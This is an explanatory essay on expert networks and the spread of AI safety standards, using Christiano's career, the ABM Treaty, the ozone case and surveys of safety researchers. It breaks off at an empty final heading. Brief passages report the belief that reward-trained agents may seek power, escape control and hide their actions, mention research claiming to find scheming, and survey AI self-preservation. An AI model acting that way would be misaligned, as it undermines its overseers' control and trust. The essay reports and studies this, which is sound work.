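# Epistemic communities and the spread of AI safety standards

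## What are epistemic communities and AI safety standards?

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, criteria for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Decision makers consult them on technical questions. An AI safety standard is a written rule or procedure for making an AI system safe, or for showing that it is safe. Some standards are voluntary plans that a single company writes for itself, and others are law. Few legislators can judge without help whether a test of an AI model is good, so they ask specialists, and some prominent specialists have worked for the companies the rules cover.

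Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, has held posts on almost every side of this arrangement. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project there to test developers' models from outside. The project is now a separate evaluator, METR, whose page *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former board member and technical adviser. In 2023 the British government told Parliament that he would join the external advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce. He was one of the first five trustees of a body that elects part of the board of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. He gave up that seat in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job there was to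 test the most capable models and contribute guidance on testing them and reducing their risks.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He remained a senior technical adviser at the government office, which was by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a government agency, not a standards committee, but it has a seat on the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's web page, lists NIST as a participant alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and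 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit.

Someone with such a career may bring knowledge of how the models work to the people who test them and write the rules, and this may improve the rules. The companies may also gain a say, through former and future colleagues, over the rules they will have to follow. Both can be true of the same person, and a list of the posts they have held is not enough to tell which applies.

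### Haas's definition

The usual definition of an epistemic community comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who wanted to explain how states agree on problems, such as damage to the ozone layer, that their leaders do not understand well enough to know what they want. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) described a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common, and Christiano's account of his latest move contains an example of each.

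Members of an epistemic community share values that give them a reason to act. Haas called these values normative and principled beliefs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) treats a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI as something developers must prevent, even if doing so slows progress.

They also share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and therefore which policies would help. Christiano's account has two steps. First, developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and an agent trained to collect as much reward as it can may acquire a motive to seek power, escape control and hide what it has done. Second, AI systems that can do AI research would improve their successors, which would do the research faster still, so the danger could grow more quickly than anyone's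 ability to correct it. Accepting both steps gives a person grounds for particular rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous behaviour before automating research. Someone who also wants to avoid catastrophe but rejects these steps may see no use in those rules.

Third, the members agree on what counts as good evidence. Christiano asks the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He has spent much of his career on one source of such evidence, evaluations, in which testers measure what a model can or will do under set conditions. But two researchers could accept every evaluation result and still give very different estimates of the risk of losing control. Christiano puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and adds that these figures are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

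The fourth element is what Haas called a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that members direct at a set of problems, presumably because they believe this will make people better off. Christiano wants developers to publish evidence about risk and work towards "shared safety standards", followed by coordination among governments. This is one person's statement, and whether enough researchers share all four elements to form a community is an empirical question.

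### Experts, professions, interest groups and campaigns

Haas set epistemic communities apart from other groups by asking which kinds of belief the members share.

| | Members share causal beliefs | Members do not share causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share values** | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| **Members do not share values** | Profession or discipline | Legislature or government agency |

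In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, who agree on both the aims of economic policy and how economies work, can be an epistemic community within it. Machine-learning engineers, like economists, are a profession. They largely agree on how to train a model, but they use that knowledge for employers and causes that have little in common. Supporters of a campaign to halt AI development share a goal, but one may fear a loss of control, another unemployment and a third the power consumption of data centres, and they need not agree on how any of these harms would come about.

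Trade bodies are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices for AI safety and security and supports the development of standards. Its staff and the engineers of its member firms may well share causal beliefs and a sincere concern for safety, but the firms also share a commercial interest in which practices become the standard. Classifying groups by their beliefs does not help much when the same people have both the beliefs and the interest.

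Haas offered a test for such cases. He argued that experts would withdraw from the policy debate if they found anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, and that an interest group would not. His example was the international management of whaling, which involved whale biologists, whaling industry managers and a coalition of environmentalists. A biologist whose theory of whale populations failed would have no basis for advice about quotas, while a whaling manager would still want the same quota and could look for another argument. Withdrawal need not be permanent, since Haas expected members to argue intensely among themselves over new information, refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. In practice, applying the test means checking whether experts withdraw or revise their advice when the evidence contradicts the beliefs behind it.

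Applying Haas's test to AI would require results that contradict the experts' beliefs. Suppose that increasingly capable agents, trained for reward as they are now, kept showing no tendency to evade control in evaluations that safety researchers themselves consider sound. Researchers who had called for strict controls because of that tendency ought then to soften or drop their advice. Christiano writes that recent incidents have made the danger more than theoretical, so he does accept that evidence can strengthen the belief. But his response to supporting evidence doesn't show how he would respond to contrary evidence, which is what Haas's test is about.

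The test is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the members themselves decide what counts as an anomaly, because Peter Haas defined their standards of validity as internal to the community. He contrasted this with the view of Ernst Haas, another political scientist, who required such communities to submit their beliefs to tests of reality that outsiders share. Peter Haas was sceptical that universal tests of this kind exist, and doubted whether outsiders could evaluate a community's claims even if they accepted that it had its own standards. A group that is good at explaining away awkward results could therefore pass for an epistemic community for a long time. Second, he supposed that shared beliefs would offset or outweigh any pressure on members to give advice that suits powerful politicians or their own careers. This prediction is most doubtful where an expert's next job may be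 with a company that the advice affects.

### Kinds of safety standard, by legal force

The word "standard" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use the narrow sense, defining a standard as a document that is established by consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and sets rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) likewise distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies publish. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* also uses the narrow sense, but observes that guidance from industry consortia and government institutes often does a similar job. The broad sense includes all of these documents, and is needed to follow a rule as it passes from one kind of document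 to another.

A company's own policy is the legally weakest kind of AI safety standard. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish frontier safety policies, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. A developer can ordinarily amend its policy without outside approval. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) uses the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples because they are among the longest established.

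An industry code is a set of practices that several companies agree to follow, usually through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. A firm that departs from the code has to explain itself to its competitors, who expect it to comply. The code has no more legal force than a company policy unless a contract or a law refers to it. The same is true of voluntary government guidelines, although officials write them.

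Formal standards are standards in the narrow sense. Committees of companies, agencies, academics and other interested parties draft them by consensus, and the responsible body reviews them every few years. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following it is voluntary, but customers can insist on a certificate, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts, who said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that uptake of other international AI standards was low.

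A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives companies a "presumption of conformity" once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. This means the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for this purpose under the EU's AI Act. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirements, so most firms have a strong reason to follow the standard.

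Statutes, such as the AI Act, are at the top and bind companies whether or not they agree. Legislators can also make a voluntary formal standard mandatory by referring to it in a law, and companies must then follow wording that a committee chose.

A rule's place in this order does not determine how strict it is. A company's own policy may commit it to more than any statute requires, and a formal standard may require little beyond good record-keeping. Rules also move from one level to another. In September 2025 NIST was preparing an early draft of a standard on testing AI systems. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum offered the agency the consensus that its member firms had already reached in their own technical reports. By June 2026 the US committee had begun a formal standard on managing the risks of frontier AI. In *Help Shape Standards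 for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited government, academia and civil society to take part alongside industry. The announcement included an endorsement from the Forum's executive director.

### Diffusion, ties and stakes

Diffusion is the process by which one organisation's adoption of a rule changes the chance that others adopt it. If five companies publish similar policies within a year, that is diffusion if they copied one another, but not if each reacted separately to the same threat of legislation.

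One possible channel is cross-membership, in which one person holds roles, at once or in succession, in two or more of the organisations that make, advise on or follow standards. Christiano has held roles in both ways, while Peter Cihon has mostly moved from one to the next. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), which he wrote as an affiliate of a research centre at Oxford, Cihon complained that the leading AI laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from the standards bodies and urged them to join. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the non-profit on the US standards committee's list, funded the report. Cihon later led AI policy at GitHub, the software platform that Microsoft owns, and according to TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*, he now leads standards development at the same US government office that employs Christiano. The laboratories did come to take standards seriously, as he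 had hoped, but they may have done so without any influence from him.

A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could bias a person's professional judgement, whether or not it does, so saying that someone has one is not an accusation. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, resigned as an Anthropic trustee in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Regulatory capture occurs when public rules shift towards the interests of the industry they govern, which can happen without any individual having a conflict of interest.

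American officials have treated such ties very differently in different cases. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Collin Burns lost the directorship of the government's AI centre in April 2026 after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic. Five months later Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's parent and kept his post at the centre, on condition that his work at the centre exclude all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. It is unclear whether that condition covers a general standard that would apply to every developer, including OpenAI.

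An expert is disinterested when he or she has no personal stake in which answer turns out to be right or which rule wins. A disinterested expert can still have values, which Haas's definition requires. A researcher who badly wants to prevent a catastrophe, for example, can be disinterested about whether a particular test detects it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" in this sense: the company wanted people who cared about the long-term effects of AI and would not grow richer if Anthropic did. Money is the easiest stake to see, but a reputation built on one method of evaluation is also a stake, as is a job that depends on pleasing a superior. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported critics' worry that the government centre might alter or mute its findings in deference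 to the industry. The centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, so they could have a reason to prefer one finding to another even if they owned no shares in any AI company.

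## How do experts' shared beliefs become adopted rules?

Experts seldom have the authority to adopt a rule, so they have to convince officials or company managers who do. Haas called the three steps in this process uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. First, decision makers face a problem they do not understand and ask for advice. The experts then explain what causes it and what could be done. Finally, the experts' view becomes part of organisations and procedures that go on applying it after the argument is over. Haas was writing about governments, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, pointed out that expert networks also influence companies and other private decision makers.

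### The three steps and where they fail

Uncertainty, in the fairly narrow sense used here, arises when a government's success depends heavily on what other governments choose, or when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Officials then want an explanation of how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it, which neither raw data nor guesses about a rival's intentions can provide. They do not always notice how little they understand, so they often ask only after a crisis or a failed policy. According to Haas, experts have the most room to shape policy when officials are regulating something for the first time and hold no firm views about it.

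Officials may never ask experts for advice, or may want something other than an answer when they do. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, while many scholars of politics expect leaders to listen only when the advice serves goals they already have. An official can also use an expert's statistics to justify waiting, and leave the problem to a successor.

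Experts interpret the available evidence to answer officials' questions, and they give officials a causal explanation and a short list of options. They can show who would gain and lose from a measure and how one problem affects another. Sometimes they persuade a government that its interests differ from what it had thought. Ruling options out can matter as much as proposing them, because officials then choose from what is left.

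This step can fail because the experts disagree. Haas observed that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of growth-promoting hormones in livestock. European and American experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and their conclusions served to justify different policies. Even a firm consensus need not produce a common rule. Experts studying international commodity agreements concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts to coordinate policy collapsed.

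Officials have to accept the experts' interpretation before it can be institutionalised, and it helps greatly if some of the experts hold posts in agencies, advisory bodies or international secretariats. Institutionalisation produces a rule and an organisation that keeps applying it. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) concluded that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help create. Ministries may ignore experts who never obtain such posts, or protect their own authority. Earlier research on cooperation between officials of different countries also found that their links weakened once an issue became prominent enough to count as high politics.

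Durability has a drawback, because organisations rarely reconsider old choices without a crisis. In the 1970s Norway's oil ministry applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to oil tankers. Organisations can thus carry over a rule that experts wrote for one technology to another, whether or not it suits the new one.

### Nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty

Cold War arms controllers wanted to know how two countries with nuclear missiles could avoid a war that neither wanted. No such war had taken place, so leaders had no experience of one and depended on theories and abstract models. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced how a network of American experts supplied these theories and models, and how the network's ideas spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

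The treaty rested on the idea that missile defences could make war more likely. A country that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has no need to strike first. If its enemy builds a missile shield, it may fear that the few missiles left after an attack would not get through. It then has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them. The two enemies would therefore be safer if both agreed to remain vulnerable. It seems unlikely that anyone would have proposed this without the theory.

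The experts worked closely with the American government, which according to Cross had selected the group. A blogger's reading notes, *Adler* (2008), quote part of Adler's list of what the network did. The network helped officials think through their bargaining positions, proposed ways to verify compliance, and suggested reviews of the treaty and conditions for withdrawing from it. It also passed arms control ideas to the Soviet Union. The American government based its negotiations on the experts' expectations, and the treaty limited each country to two defended sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each.

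The treaty remained in force for about a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. This fits Haas's claim that institutions can keep cooperation going after the balance of power that produced it has changed. But the treaty ended in 2002, when the United States used its right to withdraw.

A government could also have wanted the treaty without believing the theory. Adler was arguing against structural realism, which explains what states do by the distribution of power among them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers another reason for doubt. It argues that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once, without solid consensus on what arms control is for. Its main example is the ABM Treaty, which some supporters wanted for disarmament, some for stability, and others for an advantage over the other side. An American who expected the treaty to limit Soviet missile defenses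 more than American ones could support it without accepting the argument about stability.

Adler's explanation is most convincing about the content of the treaty, because power may explain why two rivals made a deal but less easily explains why they chose to restrict defences. The Soviet side is harder to judge. If Soviet officials were arguing among themselves that defences were destabilising before they decided to negotiate, the American ideas probably had some effect. If they took up the argument only afterwards, they may have been using it to justify a decision made on other grounds.

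### The ozone layer

In the ozone case, the experts had measurements but at first disagreed about what they meant. The independent scientist James Lovelock detected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, in the atmosphere, but assumed they were inert and harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, and that the chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers who accepted this explanation pressed for regulation.

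Much was still unknown. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of them. The models projected ozone levels a hundred years ahead, and small changes in the assumptions made a large difference. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year, the projected harm to public health was 90% greater than if they grew by 1.2%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, the kind of shock that Haas expected to make officials seek advice.

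Members of the community gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to what Haas called "the capture of various decision-making channels". *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching graphic based on his work, lists Molina and Rowland as members alongside Robert Watson of NASA and two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. Counting him as a member makes the community's influence difficult to measure, since it then influenced the negotiations almost by definition.

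In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments committed industrialised countries to halving their consumption of CFCs by 1999. In June 1990, a conference of 93 countries agreed to phase the chemicals out. Haas credited the experts with influencing the timing and strictness of the controls. He argued that, above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, and that this changed the situation facing every other government and firm. He drew on government and United Nations files and on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990. People interviewed so soon after a diplomatic success may overrate their own part in it, though the files provide some check on that.

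Industry interest remains a serious rival explanation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies had a central role because ozone depletion could be addressed mainly through technology. He accepts that regulation forced some innovation, but objects to the usual picture in which states set standards and companies merely adapt. A producer that expected to lead the market in substitutes could gain from a worldwide limit on CFCs, whatever its managers believed about chlorine's effect on ozone. Haas has a partial reply, which is that atmospheric scientists employed in industry kept to their conclusions even when these went against their company's immediate economic needs. That is good evidence that the scientists were sincere, but it doesn't explain why the managers went along with them. It would help to know whether DuPont accepted limits before or after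 it could see a profit in the alternatives.

State power also played some part. When Senator John Chafee asked at a May 1987 hearing whether his own bills had helped in negotiating a strong treaty, Benedick said they had. So some governments may have been responding to the US Congress as well as to the scientific evidence. The European Community's position depended partly on which countries sat on the small committee that drafted it. The drafting committee could support stricter controls while Britain was not a member, although Britain could still block them in the full committee, which worked by consensus.

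### When experts have more influence

Cross collected the conditions that later studies had associated with experts' influence. Experts do better when officials are unhappy with past policies, when they can reach the most senior decision makers, and when they arrive early enough to shape the terms of the debate. They also do better when their opponents are divided, when they have respected quantitative data, and when their proposals fit the norms of existing institutions. Most of the studies examined single cases, many of them about the environment. These studies are a reasonable guide to where to look for influence, but they cannot show how much each condition contributes.

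Dunlop found 638 works across 54 disciplines that cited Haas's 1992 introduction, but few of them had checked whether a group held the four kinds of shared belief in his definition of an epistemic community. Most used the term loosely for any experts who advise on policy. She also warned that Haas's own cases show the most influence experts can have, so they are a poor guide to their typical influence.

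Cross hypothesizes that the more cohesive an epistemic community is, the more influence it has. She proposed measuring cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A community need not score highly on all four measures. Her evidence comes largely from European diplomacy. She found that the ambassadors who represent member states in Brussels tend to avoid hard bargaining, even though they receive instructions from their capitals and have good reasons to bargain hard. They often try to persuade their own governments of the benefits of common action. Senior military officials whose instructions conflict with an existing consensus sometimes stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

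This is plausible, and it helps explain why some groups succeed and others fail, which Haas's emphasis on crises does not. Cross argued that uncertainty is a normal condition of international politics, so the amount of it cannot explain the difference. But Adler's arms controllers do not fit her account well. He described them as several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and political rivals, yet they helped to shape a major treaty. Perhaps experts need to agree only on the proposal in front of them. A researcher who infers cohesion from a group's agreement, and then uses cohesion to explain that agreement, would also be reasoning in a circle. Finally, a united group may be persuasive about something false, and Haas was explicit that his approach concerns the influence of advice, not its correctness.

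Some experts never form an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (2015), Cross studied two European Union security agencies and concluded that their highly qualified staff had not formed one in either case. She blamed a strict hierarchy combined with a narrow mandate in the European Defence Agency, and professional secrecy in the EU's intelligence centre. People who value secrecy deliberate less freely with their peers, and she listed computer technology and parts of the corporate world among the fields where such secrecy is common. A narrow mandate was not enough by itself to prevent a community from forming. The committee of member states' ambassadors began with the limited job of preparing ministers' meetings, but its members treated one another as equals, and it became a powerful body in its own right.

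Critics have doubted that experts have much influence, even when they agree. Ronald Krebs, whom Cross discusses, accepted that experts may dominate technical questions such as the effects of pollution, but thought that leaders rarely consult them on the basic issues of international politics. Cross answered that many expert groups work inside government and have direct access to decisions. This addresses the objection about access, but leaders can still ignore the advice they hear.

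G. John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement negotiated by Britain and the United States supports some of this scepticism. In Cross's account, experts who favoured Keynesian policies, including economists and officials in both countries, persuaded their governments in the negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement. But Haas called this a limiting case, because the experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. He wrote that such networks influenced the form of particular policies, but that how far states followed their preferences still depended heavily on international power. Dunlop adds that decision makers had assembled this group themselves to guide a move away from unregulated free trade. If so, politicians had already chosen the goal and wanted help achieving it. The same division could arise in AI policy, with experts deciding how to measure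 a dangerous capability while governments and companies decide whether to release a model that has it.

### How decision makers learn

Experts are rarely still involved when officials make the final decision, so Dunlop argued that researchers should first ask what the officials learned from them. She set out five ways this learning can happen. Suppose experts tell a regulator that companies should let outsiders test their AI models. The regulator may revise its beliefs as evidence comes in because it wants a policy that works. Dunlop called this instrumental learning. Alternatively, persuasion and socialisation may lead the regulator to share the experts' values and see its own task differently.

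In the other pathways, regulators care less about whether the experts are right. In learning as calculation, a regulator uses the advice to win control of a policy area or to strengthen the case for a decision it has already made. In learning as legitimacy, it wants the authority that well-known experts give a rule. Once a group of advisers is an established part of the bureaucracy, officials may also follow its advice out of habit, without examining it.

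These pathways could all lead to the same rule on outside testing, but what happened to it later would probably depend on the pathway. If new evidence showed that the tests missed most dangerous behaviour, a regulator that had learned instrumentally ought to change the rule. One that had adopted it for appearances might keep it as long as people still respected the experts, and one acting from habit might not notice the evidence. Dunlop advised against relying on any one pathway. In her research on growth hormones, European Commission officials first used their experts in a calculating way and later came to share more of the experts' outlook.

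### Expert advice and other causes of diffusion

A rule can spread without any expert persuading anyone. Political scientists commonly distinguish four other causes of diffusion: learning from results, competition, coercion and imitation. Each leaves somewhat different evidence.

| Cause | Why an organisation adopts the rule | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Experts have convinced it that the rule deals with a real cause of harm | Adoption follows contact with the experts, and internal papers use their reasoning, even before anyone has results |
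| Learning from results | The rule has worked elsewhere | Adoption comes after the results are known, and failures elsewhere discourage it |
| Competition | It fears losing customers, staff or investment to rivals | Adoption follows that of direct rivals, and organisations outside the market hold back |
| Coercion | A more powerful body demands the rule or attaches it to money or market access | Adoption follows the demand, and compliance weakens if the pressure ends |
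| Imitation | It wants to resemble an organisation it respects | It copies details without assessing them, including some that do not suit it |

Similar wording alone is weak evidence of how a rule spread. Two companies may have identical clauses because one imitated the other or because the same expert advised both. Adoption dates are more useful, since a developer that adopts a testing rule before any other company has results from it cannot have learned from those results. Internal records of the options managers considered and rejected would be even better, but companies have little reason to publish them.

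The causes can also follow one another. If Haas is right about ozone, expert advice moved the United States and DuPont, and other governments and firms then had to respond to what those two had done. Someone who studied only the later adopters might find competition and coercion and conclude that the scientists were unimportant, while someone who studied only the United States might credit the scientists with persuading the whole world. Experts can also contribute to learning from results, since they often report what has happened elsewhere. It is therefore safer to explain each adoption separately before saying what caused a rule to spread.

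Haas recommended testing whether experts influenced a decision by tracing the process in detail. A researcher identifies the members of the community, establishes their beliefs from early publications, testimony and speeches, and follows their dealings with decision makers over time. The researcher then asks which credible alternatives the experts' influence ruled out, and whether something else could explain the decision. Haas also wanted to compare places where the community had been active with places where it had not, before, during and after its involvement. For AI safety standards, the most useful comparison would be a developer that had little contact with safety researchers but faced the same laws, customers and competitors as the rest. If it adopted the same rule at about the same time for its own reasons, expert advice would look much less important.

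## Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

Tracing experts' influence as Haas recommended requires first knowing who belongs to the community and what its members believe. This is hard for AI safety because people disagree about what the field includes. Under one simple definition, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but at odds with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work. Haas's criteria are easier to apply to the narrower group of people who work on severe risks, such as losing control of an AI system.

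Belfield (2020) gave an early answer in *Activism by the AI Community*, but for a much larger group than safety researchers. He counted researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and non-profit staff as one community, and argued that it met Haas's criteria. His evidence was their activism between 2013 and 2019. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. Fifty people pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and Google let the contract lapse.

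Belfield thought most of the conditions that Cross linked to expert influence were present, including access to senior decision makers and early involvement in the issue. But he also offered a different explanation, that AI specialists were scarce and had strong bargaining power. That fits the Google case better. A manager who gives way because staff might resign has not necessarily learned anything from their expertise. Belfield left open whether the community would stay cohesive.

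### Ahmed and colleagues' study

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the narrower group in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) and concluded that it is an epistemic community. They asked how it develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. Ahmed did this research with colleagues at Princeton, according to the university's seminar announcement, *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. The work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field.

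The researchers used a qualitative method, describing four places where members produce ideas and pass them on: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. To illustrate how people join the community, they described an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a society that reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about AI and humanity's future, and decides on a career reducing the risks. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and, in the evenings, reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

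In the researchers' account, these practices reinforce one another. The ideas behind them come from effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk. Members' moral convictions are so closely tied to their claims to knowledge that an outsider has to understand the culture before judging the claims. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them lasting influence over how others think about AI.

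Ahmed worries that such a group can spread one way of thinking. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to understand how people come to accept beliefs about AI with little criticism and build their careers around them. She also thought that well-funded voices were crowding out others, and that members sometimes played down their links to effective altruism. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI came from the safety field. A non-expert reader could take their views for the consensus.

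The study shows how a group could come to share beliefs, but it is weaker evidence of how far its members actually share them. Ahmed and colleagues defined an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, a looser definition than Haas's. They also chose not to examine other expert groups in depth, so they cannot say whether safety researchers think more alike than their critics do. Ahmed has also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

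### How people in the field respond

Several people in the field accept that it is insular, and some defend the reasons for this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very slow for work on the most advanced models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to hire people he already knew for a new team than to vet strangers.

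Others are more critical. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in mainstream venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders close to them. Transformer also quotes researchers who take the danger of scheming AI seriously but warn of groupthink, because a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming.

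These complaints support Ahmed's description of a close-knit group, but they also show members arguing in public about methods and priorities, as Haas expected of a working epistemic community. *Transformer* published the criticism even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much of the field.

### Shared values and causal beliefs

Shared values are the easiest of Haas's four criteria to establish. People who work on severe AI risk want to prevent a catastrophe, and most of them would accept some delay to do so. They need not agree on much else. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. Someone who cares only about people alive today also has good reason to fear losing control of AI.

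It is harder to say whether AI safety researchers share causal beliefs. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average scores for five of the statements.

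| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

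The groups disagree most about whether the risk is overstated and whether people could always switch off a misbehaving system. They disagree least about self-preservation, although it is central to many arguments about losing control of AI, including Christiano's. Doubt that anyone could correct an AI with dangerous motives may therefore distinguish safety researchers more than a theory of how AI acquires those motives.

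This is only suggestive, because safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and most of them came from the fellowship that funded Field's work. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from just seven people.

Field found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. He suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about these risks may also be more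 likely to read about the concept.

Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views. The safety readings would probably have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, though a brief excerpt is a weak test. In the survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so opinions have probably changed.

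Interviews suggest that safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how advanced AI might go wrong and what would help. The interviewer asked them to give their own views without deferring to others, and found the field more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. Public statements may hide these differences, since people who sign a joint letter need to agree only on its text.

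### Shared tests of evidence

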